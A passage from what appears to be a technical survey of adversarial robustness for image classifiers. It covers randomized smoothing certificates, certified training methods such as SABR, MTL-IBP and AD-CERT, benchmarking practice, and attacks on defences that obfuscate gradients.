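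For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The points labelled A therefore fill a half-space, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This boundary lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the centre of the cloud towards it by the length of δ leaves A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

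where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), which is the certified radius. With pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary is 0.64 away. A perturbation of length 0.3 leaves class A with at least 75% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

With more than two classes, a second half-space on the far side represents the runner-up. The runner-up's share of the vote grows to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ) and equals the top class's share at the radius in the full formula.

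The half-space classifier also shows that certifying a larger radius would need more information about f. It agrees with everything known about the vote, and any perturbation along δ longer than r changes its majority. For a linear two-class classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond the certified radius.

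The two-input network from the earlier sections shows how the vote and the network can differ. At the input (0.5, 0.5) with σ = 0.5, the network classifies about 97.1% of the noisy copies correctly, which gives a certified radius of 0.95. The network's nearest error is at (0.5, −0.375), 0.875 away, so the smoothed classifier is different from the network and slightly more robust. The certified ball also contains the box that IBP failed to certify, since the corners of the box are 0.71 from its centre. This works well only because there are two inputs. With thousands of pixels, the corners of a box are much farther from its centre relative to the length of its sides.

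### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure for certifying one input is:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on pA from the count, with a failure probability of 0.001.
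4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

The second sample must be new because using the same votes to pick the class and estimate its share would tend to overestimate the share of a class that came out ahead by chance. If the first sample picks a class that isn't the most common one under noise, the bound on its share will nearly always fall below one half and the procedure will abstain. For each input, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1%. The certified class can still be incorrect, since a certificate only proves that the answer stays constant within the radius.

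With 100,000 samples, the confidence bound reduces the certified radius only slightly for ordinary votes. If 99% of the copies agree, the procedure certifies a radius of 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if the probability were known to be exactly 99%.

But the sample size limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No input can get a larger certificate, even if f gives the same answer everywhere and g is perfectly robust. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ, and a tenth as many would lower it to about 3.2σ.

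Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, and one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would have taken about two months, so Cohen and colleagues used a sample of 500. Their 49% certified accuracy therefore has a margin of error of about four points.

Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy. The prediction procedure abstains when the top two classes are too close to separate statistically. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation just inside the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to even and make the procedure abstain often, although it will almost never return the wrong class.

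### What the noise level trades away

For a fixed vote share, the certified radius is proportional to σ, but more noise makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers the vote share. A 99% vote at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of 0.58. If doubling the noise reduces the vote to 85%, the radius falls to 0.52.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 in the main result. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the random change drowns out the small adversarial one.

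The next table shows the best noise level found for each of three radii on ImageNet. At a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

They also report 19% at a radius of 2.0 and list σ = 0.5 for it. That can't be right, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.

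High-resolution images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 by averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. The larger image can therefore tolerate about four times as much noise before its content disappears, and the certified radius can grow by the same factor.

Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with the convex adversarial polytope on CIFAR-10. When both methods used the same small residual network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest ℓ2 radii. With a 110-layer base classifier, it was ahead at every radius. They attribute the advantage on the small network to the polytope method's heavy regularisation, which can push whole filters to zero. Smoothing lets the base classifier use all its weights.

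### Making the base classifier tolerate noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives useful radii only if the classifier recognises noisy images. Ordinary networks don't, because they aren't trained on such images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured the effect of training with noise at σ = 0.5. Networks trained without noise classified a majority of the noisy copies correctly for 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 63.4% and 56.5% for networks trained with noise.

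The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image, usually at the same σ used for certification, and otherwise train normally. This takes hardly any extra time. Lecuyer and colleagues measured 0.66 seconds per training step with noise and 0.65 without.

Training with noise teaches the network to handle typical noisy copies of the original image, but a good certificate needs a large majority of votes that holds when the image is perturbed. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, therefore combined noise with adversarial training. Their attack targets the smoothed classifier, since a perturbation that fools the network on one noisy copy may leave the vote unchanged. Vote counts have no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the pixels usually changes no votes, so the attack averages the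 network's class probabilities over several noisy copies and runs PGD on the loss of that average. Training then updates the weights on noisy copies of the attacked image.

Each attack step has to process every noisy copy, so this training takes several times as much computation as ordinary PGD training. The certificate still comes from sampling, so a weak attack during training may lead to smaller radii but can't make a certificate invalid. Other methods, such as MACER, train directly for a larger certified radius without any attack.

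A third approach, denoised smoothing, leaves the classifier unchanged and passes each noisy copy of the image through a denoiser first. Salman and colleagues introduced it in 2020. The denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier, so the theorem applies without changes. The certificate holds even if the denoiser is unreliable, but removing important details or adding false ones makes the vote less decisive and shrinks the radius.

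Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are very good denoisers. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single denoising step from an existing diffusion model, followed by an existing classifier, gives strong certificates with no new training. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, ran this combination on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. It certified 64.4% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% for the noise-trained ResNet-50 in 2019. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 74.4%. The gain comes partly from better denoising and partly from a much stronger classifier.

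The denoiser makes sampling slower because every noisy copy has to pass through it as well as the classifier. In this ImageNet test, the denoiser is a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, a similar setup took 14 seconds to process 10,000 copies of one image. Cohen and colleagues' 110-layer network processed 100,000 copies in 15 seconds on an older graphics processor.

### A separate noise level for each input

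These methods all use the same σ for every image, although the best σ varies widely between images. The vote on an easy image may stay nearly unanimous under heavy noise, while a difficult image may need light noise to get any certificate. Choosing σ separately for each image could improve the results at both small and large radii.

Simply letting the noise level σ depend on the input is unsound. An attacker's perturbation may then change σ as well as the image, but the smoothing theorem applies only when the noise has the same σ around the original and perturbed images.

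Sun and colleagues solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well. Their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing, uses two smoothed classifiers:

1. An estimator chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, by a vote over noisy copies. The smoothing theorem gives a radius Rσ within which this choice can't change.
2. A classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, picks the class and gets its own radius Rc.
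3. The final certified radius is the smaller of Rσ and Rc.

Within that radius the noise level σ is constant, so the ordinary theorem applies to the classifier regardless of σ farther away. Each stage can fail through bad luck in sampling, and the two failure probabilities add up. Giving each stage half of the usual 0.001 keeps the total the same and hardly affects the radius, which fell from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example. The method therefore keeps the same probabilistic guarantee as ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

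To train the estimator, they measured each training image's certified radius at every σ on the list. The training labels reflect how much worse the other choices are, so a mistake counts for less when two noise levels give similar radii. They compared the method with Multiscale, an earlier approach that uses the largest σ on a list that still certifies the image. The ImageNet results below use a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 samples. The columns show certified accuracy in percent at each ℓ2 radius.

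| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, existing classifier | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |

Sun and colleagues report gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three middle radii. These are relative gains; the absolute differences are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At a radius of 2.0, Multiscale is clearly better.

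At every radius in the table, the better of the two fixed noise levels certifies more images than even the fine-tuned dual method. The σ = 0.5 classifier certifies no images at 2.0 only because 10,000 samples limit the radius it can certify to 1.6. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.0% of the images and the fine-tuned dual method 45.3%. At 2.0 the dual method certified more, 6.7% against 4.9%, but it reached only 3.5% without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning probably explains that advantage.

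The estimator makes mistakes, and its own certified radius limits the final radius. Adding more noise levels to the list can make these problems worse. On CIFAR-10, adding σ = 1.0 to a list of 0.25 and 0.5 extended the range of possible radii but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 48.4% to 41.3%. The dual method suits someone who wants a single classifier to cover a wide range of radii, but a well-chosen fixed σ still works better for one known radius.

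Certifying each CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Training for ImageNet required much more computation. Just measuring the best σ for the training images took 42 hours on 128 graphics processors.

### A faster method without a strict guarantee

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues presented in 2026, is meant to avoid both the thousands of noisy passes and the need for noise in training. It runs the network once on the original image and computes how the last hidden layer responds to small changes in the pixels. It then treats the network up to that layer as linear, so Gaussian noise in the pixels gives approximately Gaussian class scores with a known mean and spread. The method replaces these scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, because it is easy to sample from.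 It draws 100,000 samples, counts how often the top class wins and puts the resulting bound into the usual radius formula.

This cut the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-power computer, certification with a compact network ran 494 times faster. Lin and colleagues describe the certificates as formally valid.

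The linear approximation breaks the guarantee. The smoothing theorem needs a lower bound on how often the real network chooses the top class under noise, but the confidence bound in this method covers only the random error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution. The method does not correct the radius for the difference between that distribution and the network's actual votes. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on part of the error, between the Gaussian scores and the Dirichlet distribution. That bound contains an unspecified constant, applies when the scores vary little, and does not compare either distribution with the real network.

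The approximation is also unlikely to be accurate at these noise levels. It assumes that the noise is small, but on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 the noise typically has a length of about 28, and the greatest possible distance between two images is 55.

Lin and colleagues' own results show the mismatch. A certificate at radius zero means that the top class wins more than half of the noisy votes. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and tested at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling found a correct majority for 8.4% of the images, while the new method certified 85.4%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 100,000 votes determine the vote share to within about half a percentage point. For most images, the method therefore certifies a majority that the network doesn't have. Its radii are estimates without the strict probabilistic guarantee of ordinary randomized smoothing.

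## The case for combining attacks and bounds

Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, while networks trained with IBP lose much of their clean accuracy. Since attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and interval bounds overestimate it, training on a loss between the two might give a better network than training on either one alone.

A loss that combines attacks and bounds is usually not a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't certify that the network is robust. A complete verifier checks the network after training, and its proof holds regardless of how the network was trained. Training therefore only has to produce an accurate network that the verifier can handle within its time limit.

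COLT, a 2020 method, was an early version of this idea. It computed bounds partway through a network and ran attacks inside them. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert et al., 2022) compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of IBP with the short warm-up. COLT certified more of the test images than IBP at a radius of 2/255 (60.5% against 52.9%), but fewer at 8/255 (27.5% against 35.0%). Later methods tried to do well at both radii.

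### SABR: a smaller box around an attack

Müller and colleagues' own method is SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. It runs IBP on a small part of the permitted box, chosen by an attack. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Run PGD to find a point in the permitted box where the loss is high.
2. Set the radius of a smaller box to τε, where τ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Clip the attacked point to within (1 − τ)ε of the original image in every coordinate, so that the smaller box fits inside the permitted one.
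4. Pass the smaller box through the network with IBP, and train on the resulting loss.

With τ = 1, the clipping moves the centre back to the original image and SABR becomes ordinary IBP. With τ = 0, the box shrinks to the attacked point and SABR becomes adversarial training.

In the two-input network from the earlier sections, suppose the attack reaches (0, 0), one of the worst points. With τ = 0.2, the smaller box has radius 0.1 and its centre moves to (0.1, 0.1), so both inputs range over [0, 0.2]. The second ReLU then outputs at most 0.2, and the bound on the margin is 0 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.55. The SABR loss is 0.46, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.39 and an IBP loss of 0.83.

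If the attack stops at (0.2, 0.6) instead, the same calculation gives a margin of at least 1.35 and a loss of 0.23. This loss is below the true worst-case loss because the smaller box no longer contains a worst-case point.

Shrinking the box reduces the looseness of the bounds more than proportionally. Most ReLUs in trained networks have negative inputs, and a narrow interval is more likely than a wide one to stay below zero, where the ReLU removes its width. Müller and colleagues proved that when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, the average width after a ReLU grows more than proportionally with the width before it.

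They also compared the networks trained with each method at 2/255. On individual inputs, 26% of the ReLUs were active in the IBP network, 36% in the SABR network and 37% in the PGD network. Over the whole permitted box, 1.2% of the ReLUs were unstable in the IBP network, 3.7% in the SABR network and 65.5% in the PGD network. The SABR network therefore had nearly as many active ReLUs as the PGD network, but far fewer unstable ones for the verifier to split.

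Compared with the IBP baseline, SABR raised clean accuracy at 2/255 from 66.8% to 79.2% and certified accuracy from 52.9% to 62.8%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 48.9% to 52.4%, but certified accuracy rose only from 35.0% to 35.1%.

### TAPS: bounds first, then an attack

*TAPS* (2023) keeps the full input box and splits the network into two parts. IBP propagates the box through the first part, which gives a box of possible values at the split. PGD then searches that box for the point that causes the highest loss after the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel.

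Moving the split to the input would give adversarial training, and moving it to the output would give IBP.

Suppose that the two-input network is split just before the ReLUs. The worst point in the IBP box is z1 = 0 and z2 = 1, where the margin is −0.25, although no permitted input produces both values. An attack that starts with a positive z2 reaches this point. An attack that starts with a negative z2 lowers only z1, because the second ReLU has zero gradient there, and stops at a margin of 0.75, which happens to be the true minimum.

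Training also requires the gradient of the final loss with respect to the weights in the first part of the network. Those weights determine the ends of the box at the split, but the position of the attacked point inside the box has no well-defined gradient with respect to those ends. TAPS therefore places a "gradient connector" at the split to supply substitute gradients. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's smaller box instead of the full one.

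### MTL-IBP: a weighted average of two losses

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a much simpler combination works as well. Their method, MTL-IBP, computes both losses and averages them:

L = α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input)

The combined loss equals the IBP loss when α = 1 and the adversarial training loss when α = 0. Gowal and colleagues' loss has the same form but mixes the IBP loss with the clean loss. In the two-input example, if the attack finds a worst point, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.61.

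De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously upwards from the adversarial loss to the certified one. SABR qualifies, with τ as the parameter. They also introduced two other members. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses:

L = (loss at the attacked input)^(1 − α) · (IBP loss)^α

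In the same example, these give 0.58 and 0.57 at α = 0.5. After careful tuning, SABR and the three new losses performed about equally well, so De Palma and colleagues concluded that the ability to move between the extremes matters more than the exact formula.

The best weight for the IBP loss, α, depends heavily on the radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, α worked best at around 0.5 for a radius of 8/255 but between 0.001 and 0.01 for 2/255. At the smaller radius, a weight of at most 1% was therefore enough to make the network verifiable.

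These results can't be fully explained by a loss between the two extremes coming closer to the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation by running branch and bound on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images to estimate the worst-case loss. The networks with the best balance of clean and worst-case loss were not the ones whose training loss came closest to the estimate. Their training losses were above it at 2/255 and below it at 8/255. Because the estimate is itself an upper bound, the best networks' training losses at 2/255 clearly overestimated the worst case.

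The new losses also improved results on larger datasets. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255, Exp-IBP reached 22.7% clean and 13.3% certified accuracy, compared with 16.2% and 8.7% for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion.

### More work for the verifier

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with many values of τ and checked each network with three verifiers. At τ = 1, the three gave nearly the same certified accuracy. As τ fell, the accuracy certified by plain IBP bounds dropped quickly. The accuracy certified by a complete verifier rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and then fell once training no longer kept them verifiable.

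The choice of verifier affected the certified accuracy of the MTL-IBP networks much more at the smaller radius. At 2/255, a fast incomplete verifier certified 51.4% of the test images and branch and bound certified 63.2%. At 8/255, the figures were 34.6% and 35.4%.

Complete verification takes a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying a set of MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 and 1,585 hours on a set of SABR networks. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours and did not change how the methods compared. They argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

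### Fairer comparisons

Each new method came with better published results than the last, but researchers had used different training schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBench*, put the methods into one software library and tuned each systematically. Almost all of them did better than in their original publications, and the recent methods' advantage shrank. At 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy was 10.0 points higher than IBP's in Müller and colleagues' comparison, but 7.6 points higher with CTBench's tuning.

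CTBench still chose one network per method, often one that favoured certified accuracy. Its MTL-IBP network at 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 64.4%, up from 63.2% in the original publication, but its clean accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.8%. Which network is better depends on how much one values each measure.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared whole Pareto fronts. A network is on its method's Pareto front if no other network from that method is better on one measure without being worse on the other. To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier results to choose which settings to try next. The search varied τ or α along with the learning rate, training schedule, training radius and attack strength. They ran three searches of 100 trials each per benchmark.

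During the search, fast incomplete verifiers estimated certified accuracy. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN then checked selected networks from each front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. All main experiments used the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. The table gives clean and certified accuracy, in percent, for one network from each front.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: clean | Certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: clean | Certified |
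|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 | 55.99 | 50.98 | 35.35 | 32.12 | 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 | 60.94 | 52.47 | 34.41 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| SABR | 81.96 | 64.11 | 54.93 | 34.96 | 40.61 | 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 64.54 | 54.18 | 35.27 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly ahead at the two smaller radii. SABR tends to give higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy, though the difference in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is tiny. Another SABR network reached 64.44% certified accuracy at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds half a percentage point, because results varied by up to that much between training runs with different random seeds.

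The older methods also improved. CROWN-IBP originally reached 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy at 2/255, while one of the new networks reached 76.8% and 59.9%. For both IBP and CROWN-IBP, the search favoured a gradual shift from the clean loss to the robust loss, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

All the figures in the table are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their accuracy on the test images. They did this to match common practice in the field, though they call that practice clearly problematic. With 300 trials, some settings will do well on those images partly by chance.

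To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, and used the test images only at the end. Test-set tuning gave a better front for every method at 2/255, and for nearly every method at 8/255. They concluded that earlier publications had substantially overestimated performance. Part of the gap could come from having fewer training images, unless the final networks were retrained on all of them. But tuning on the test set clearly biases results upward, and this affects most published results for these methods.

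### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 change the adversarial half of the combination. Both use distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has already gone through adversarial training, so it is accurate and resists attacks but is very hard to verify.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call their version AD-CERT. Its loss is

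L = α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the original image, student on the attacked image)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. PGD perturbs the image to attack the student, which is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for the unmodified image.

The adversarial term in MTL-IBP is ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margin grows. The distillation term is instead smallest at a finite margin, equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 10%, the target is log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

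The next table compares teachers and students, which have the same architecture. All figures are percentages.

| Test set and radius | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | Student: clean | Student: AutoAttack | Student: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 28.2 |

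For each teacher, the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds per image. Ten images are a small sample, but the contrast with the students is large. Making the students verifiable lowered their adversarial accuracy by two to five points. Their clean accuracy fell more, by nearly 20 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Distillation has to train the student on attacked images. In a test without any IBP loss, students trained to match the teacher only on unmodified images were more than 41 points less accurate than the teacher under AutoAttack.

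The other method, CC-Dist, comes from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Its student imitates the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and the same settings, which they had tuned for AD-CERT. AD-CERT certified 65.2% at 2/255 and CC-Dist 59.8%. The published CC-Dist network certified 64.6%, with a clean accuracy of 81.6%, so most of the 5.4-point gap comes from the setup. Melis and colleagues point to the choice of teacher as the main remaining difference.

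AD-CERT beat the best previous certified accuracy for ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet by an average of only 0.37 points, which is within the variation Kaulen and colleagues found between random seeds. Their tuned MTL-IBP network reached 30.7% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same clean accuracy.

### Little progress at the larger radius

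The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, as each method's developers reported it.

| Year | Method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | IBP with short warm-up | 52.9 | 35.0 |
| 2022 | SABR | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 63.2 | 35.4 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 65.1 | 35.8 |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by about 12 points in five years. Better tuning and verification alone raised plain IBP to 56.0%, so the new methods account for about nine of the 12 points. At 8/255, the total gain was less than one point, and plain IBP did as well as MTL-IBP in Kaulen and colleagues' search. They also found that tuned IBP certified 94.0% of the digits on MNIST at 0.3, and no other method did better.

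The combined methods still have a small advantage in clean accuracy at 8/255. AD-CERT's network classified 53.7% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 48.9% for the 2021 IBP network. However, one of Kaulen and colleagues' IBP networks reached 52.6% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy, so tuning could have produced most of this gain too.

A better verifier wouldn't help much. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, AD-CERT's network classified 36.7% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 35.8%. Closing that gap would add less than one percentage point, so any large improvement has to come from a more robust network.

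SortNet, a different kind of network, does much better at 8/255, where it certified 40.4% of the images with 54.8% clean accuracy. Its design ensures that changing every pixel by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε, so a prediction is certified if the top score leads every other by more than 2ε. But SortNet scored well below SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255, where it certified 56.9%, and on Tiny ImageNet, where it certified 18.2%. Its result at 8/255 shows that the stall there is a problem for interval training of ReLU networks, and other designs may avoid it.

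### Using certified losses to resist attacks

Certified losses can also help someone who wants adversarial accuracy but doesn't need a proof. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) used them to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness during training on single-step attacks.

The IBP loss of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks fell as the number of attack steps in training increased. With 5 or 10 PGD steps, the loss also fell as the training radius grew, but it rose with the single-step method N-FGSM, which was prone to collapse in these runs. Training with multi-step attacks tends to produce networks that are closer to linear within the box, and interval bounds are tighter on such networks. This suggested that reducing the IBP loss directly during training could give some of the benefit of more attack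 steps.

The earlier one-input example shows why this might work. Its margin was 1 − 4t + 8·ReLU(t − 0.5), for t between 0 and 1. Training on FGSM could lower its loss by raising the weight of 8 to 9, which left the true minimum of −1 at t = 0.5 unchanged. The interval bound on the margin is 1 − 4 + 0 = −3, and raising the 8 to 9 doesn't change that either. Reducing the 4 to 3 raises the bound to −2 and the true minimum to −0.5. Adding an IBP term to the loss therefore favors reducing the 4, which improves the worst case, over raising the 8, which only defeats FGSM.

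When tuned for adversarial accuracy, Exp-IBP prevented the collapse in setups common in research on single-step training. In some of these setups, it matched or beat five-step PGD training while using only single-step attacks. It did relatively better with shallower networks and longer training. Under those conditions, even plain IBP beat ten-step PGD training at large radii on CIFAR-10.

This partly contradicts the usual view that certified training sacrifices adversarial accuracy for verifiability. The advantage over multi-step training appeared only in limited conditions, and the highest adversarial accuracies come from much deeper networks. Computing interval bounds also slows training, so De Palma and colleagues proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that replaces the IBP loss and needs only one extra evaluation of the network. It also prevented catastrophic overfitting and made single-step training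 more robust, while adding much less training time than Exp-IBP.

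## What surviving an attack shows and what a certificate shows

Supporters of adversarial training and certified training disagree about what counts as evidence of robustness. Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack can make almost any network look robust.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Published defences have failed in this way many times. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers all claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

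Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255, its developers reported 50% adversarial accuracy with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues attacked these models by running the encoding normally in the forward pass and using a smooth approximation to compute gradients. Their attack reduced the two figures to 0% and 30%. In the same study, a model trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and no encoding kept 47% accuracy.

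Other defences changed each input at random. This makes the gradient from any single run unreliable, but an attacker can average the gradient over many runs. One such defence, which resized and padded ImageNet pictures at random, kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its developers tried, though they had dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

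Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- Single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones.
- Attacks that ignore the gradient do better than attacks that use it.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius doesn't make attacks more successful.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, because images made to fool a different network lowered its accuracy to 67%, while its developers' own gradient attack had left it at 80%. Some researchers later took the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list doesn't cover every case.

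### A standard set of attacks

Supporters of adversarial training reply that it survived the attacks that broke the other defences. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in Mądry and colleagues' network and could not disprove its claimed robustness.

Developers still chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, which made it easy to use attacks that were too weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that start with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients.

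The two PGD versions raise different losses because an attack using cross-entropy can miss a network's weakness. Suppose we lower the constant in the two-input network from 0.75 to −0.25. The margin is then 0.75 at the centre of the box and −0.25 at the worst point, so the network is vulnerable. Multiplying the output by 1,000 leaves every classification unchanged, but it shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the centre to about e^(−750), which a computer rounds to zero, so PGD started from the centre never moves.

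AutoAttack's second loss avoids this problem by dividing one difference between scores by another:

loss = −(correct score − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

One attack uses a loss that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by the same number. On one CIFAR-10 network with vanishing gradients, this attack left 41.2% accuracy, while the version using cross-entropy left 79.7%.

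Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent publications. Accuracy was lower than published for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at about 8/255, in percent.

| Training method | Earlier figure | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Single step from a random start (Wong and colleagues) | 46.1 | 43.2 |
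| Free (Shafahi and colleagues) | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| TRADES | 56.4 | 53.1 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9 | 26.9 |

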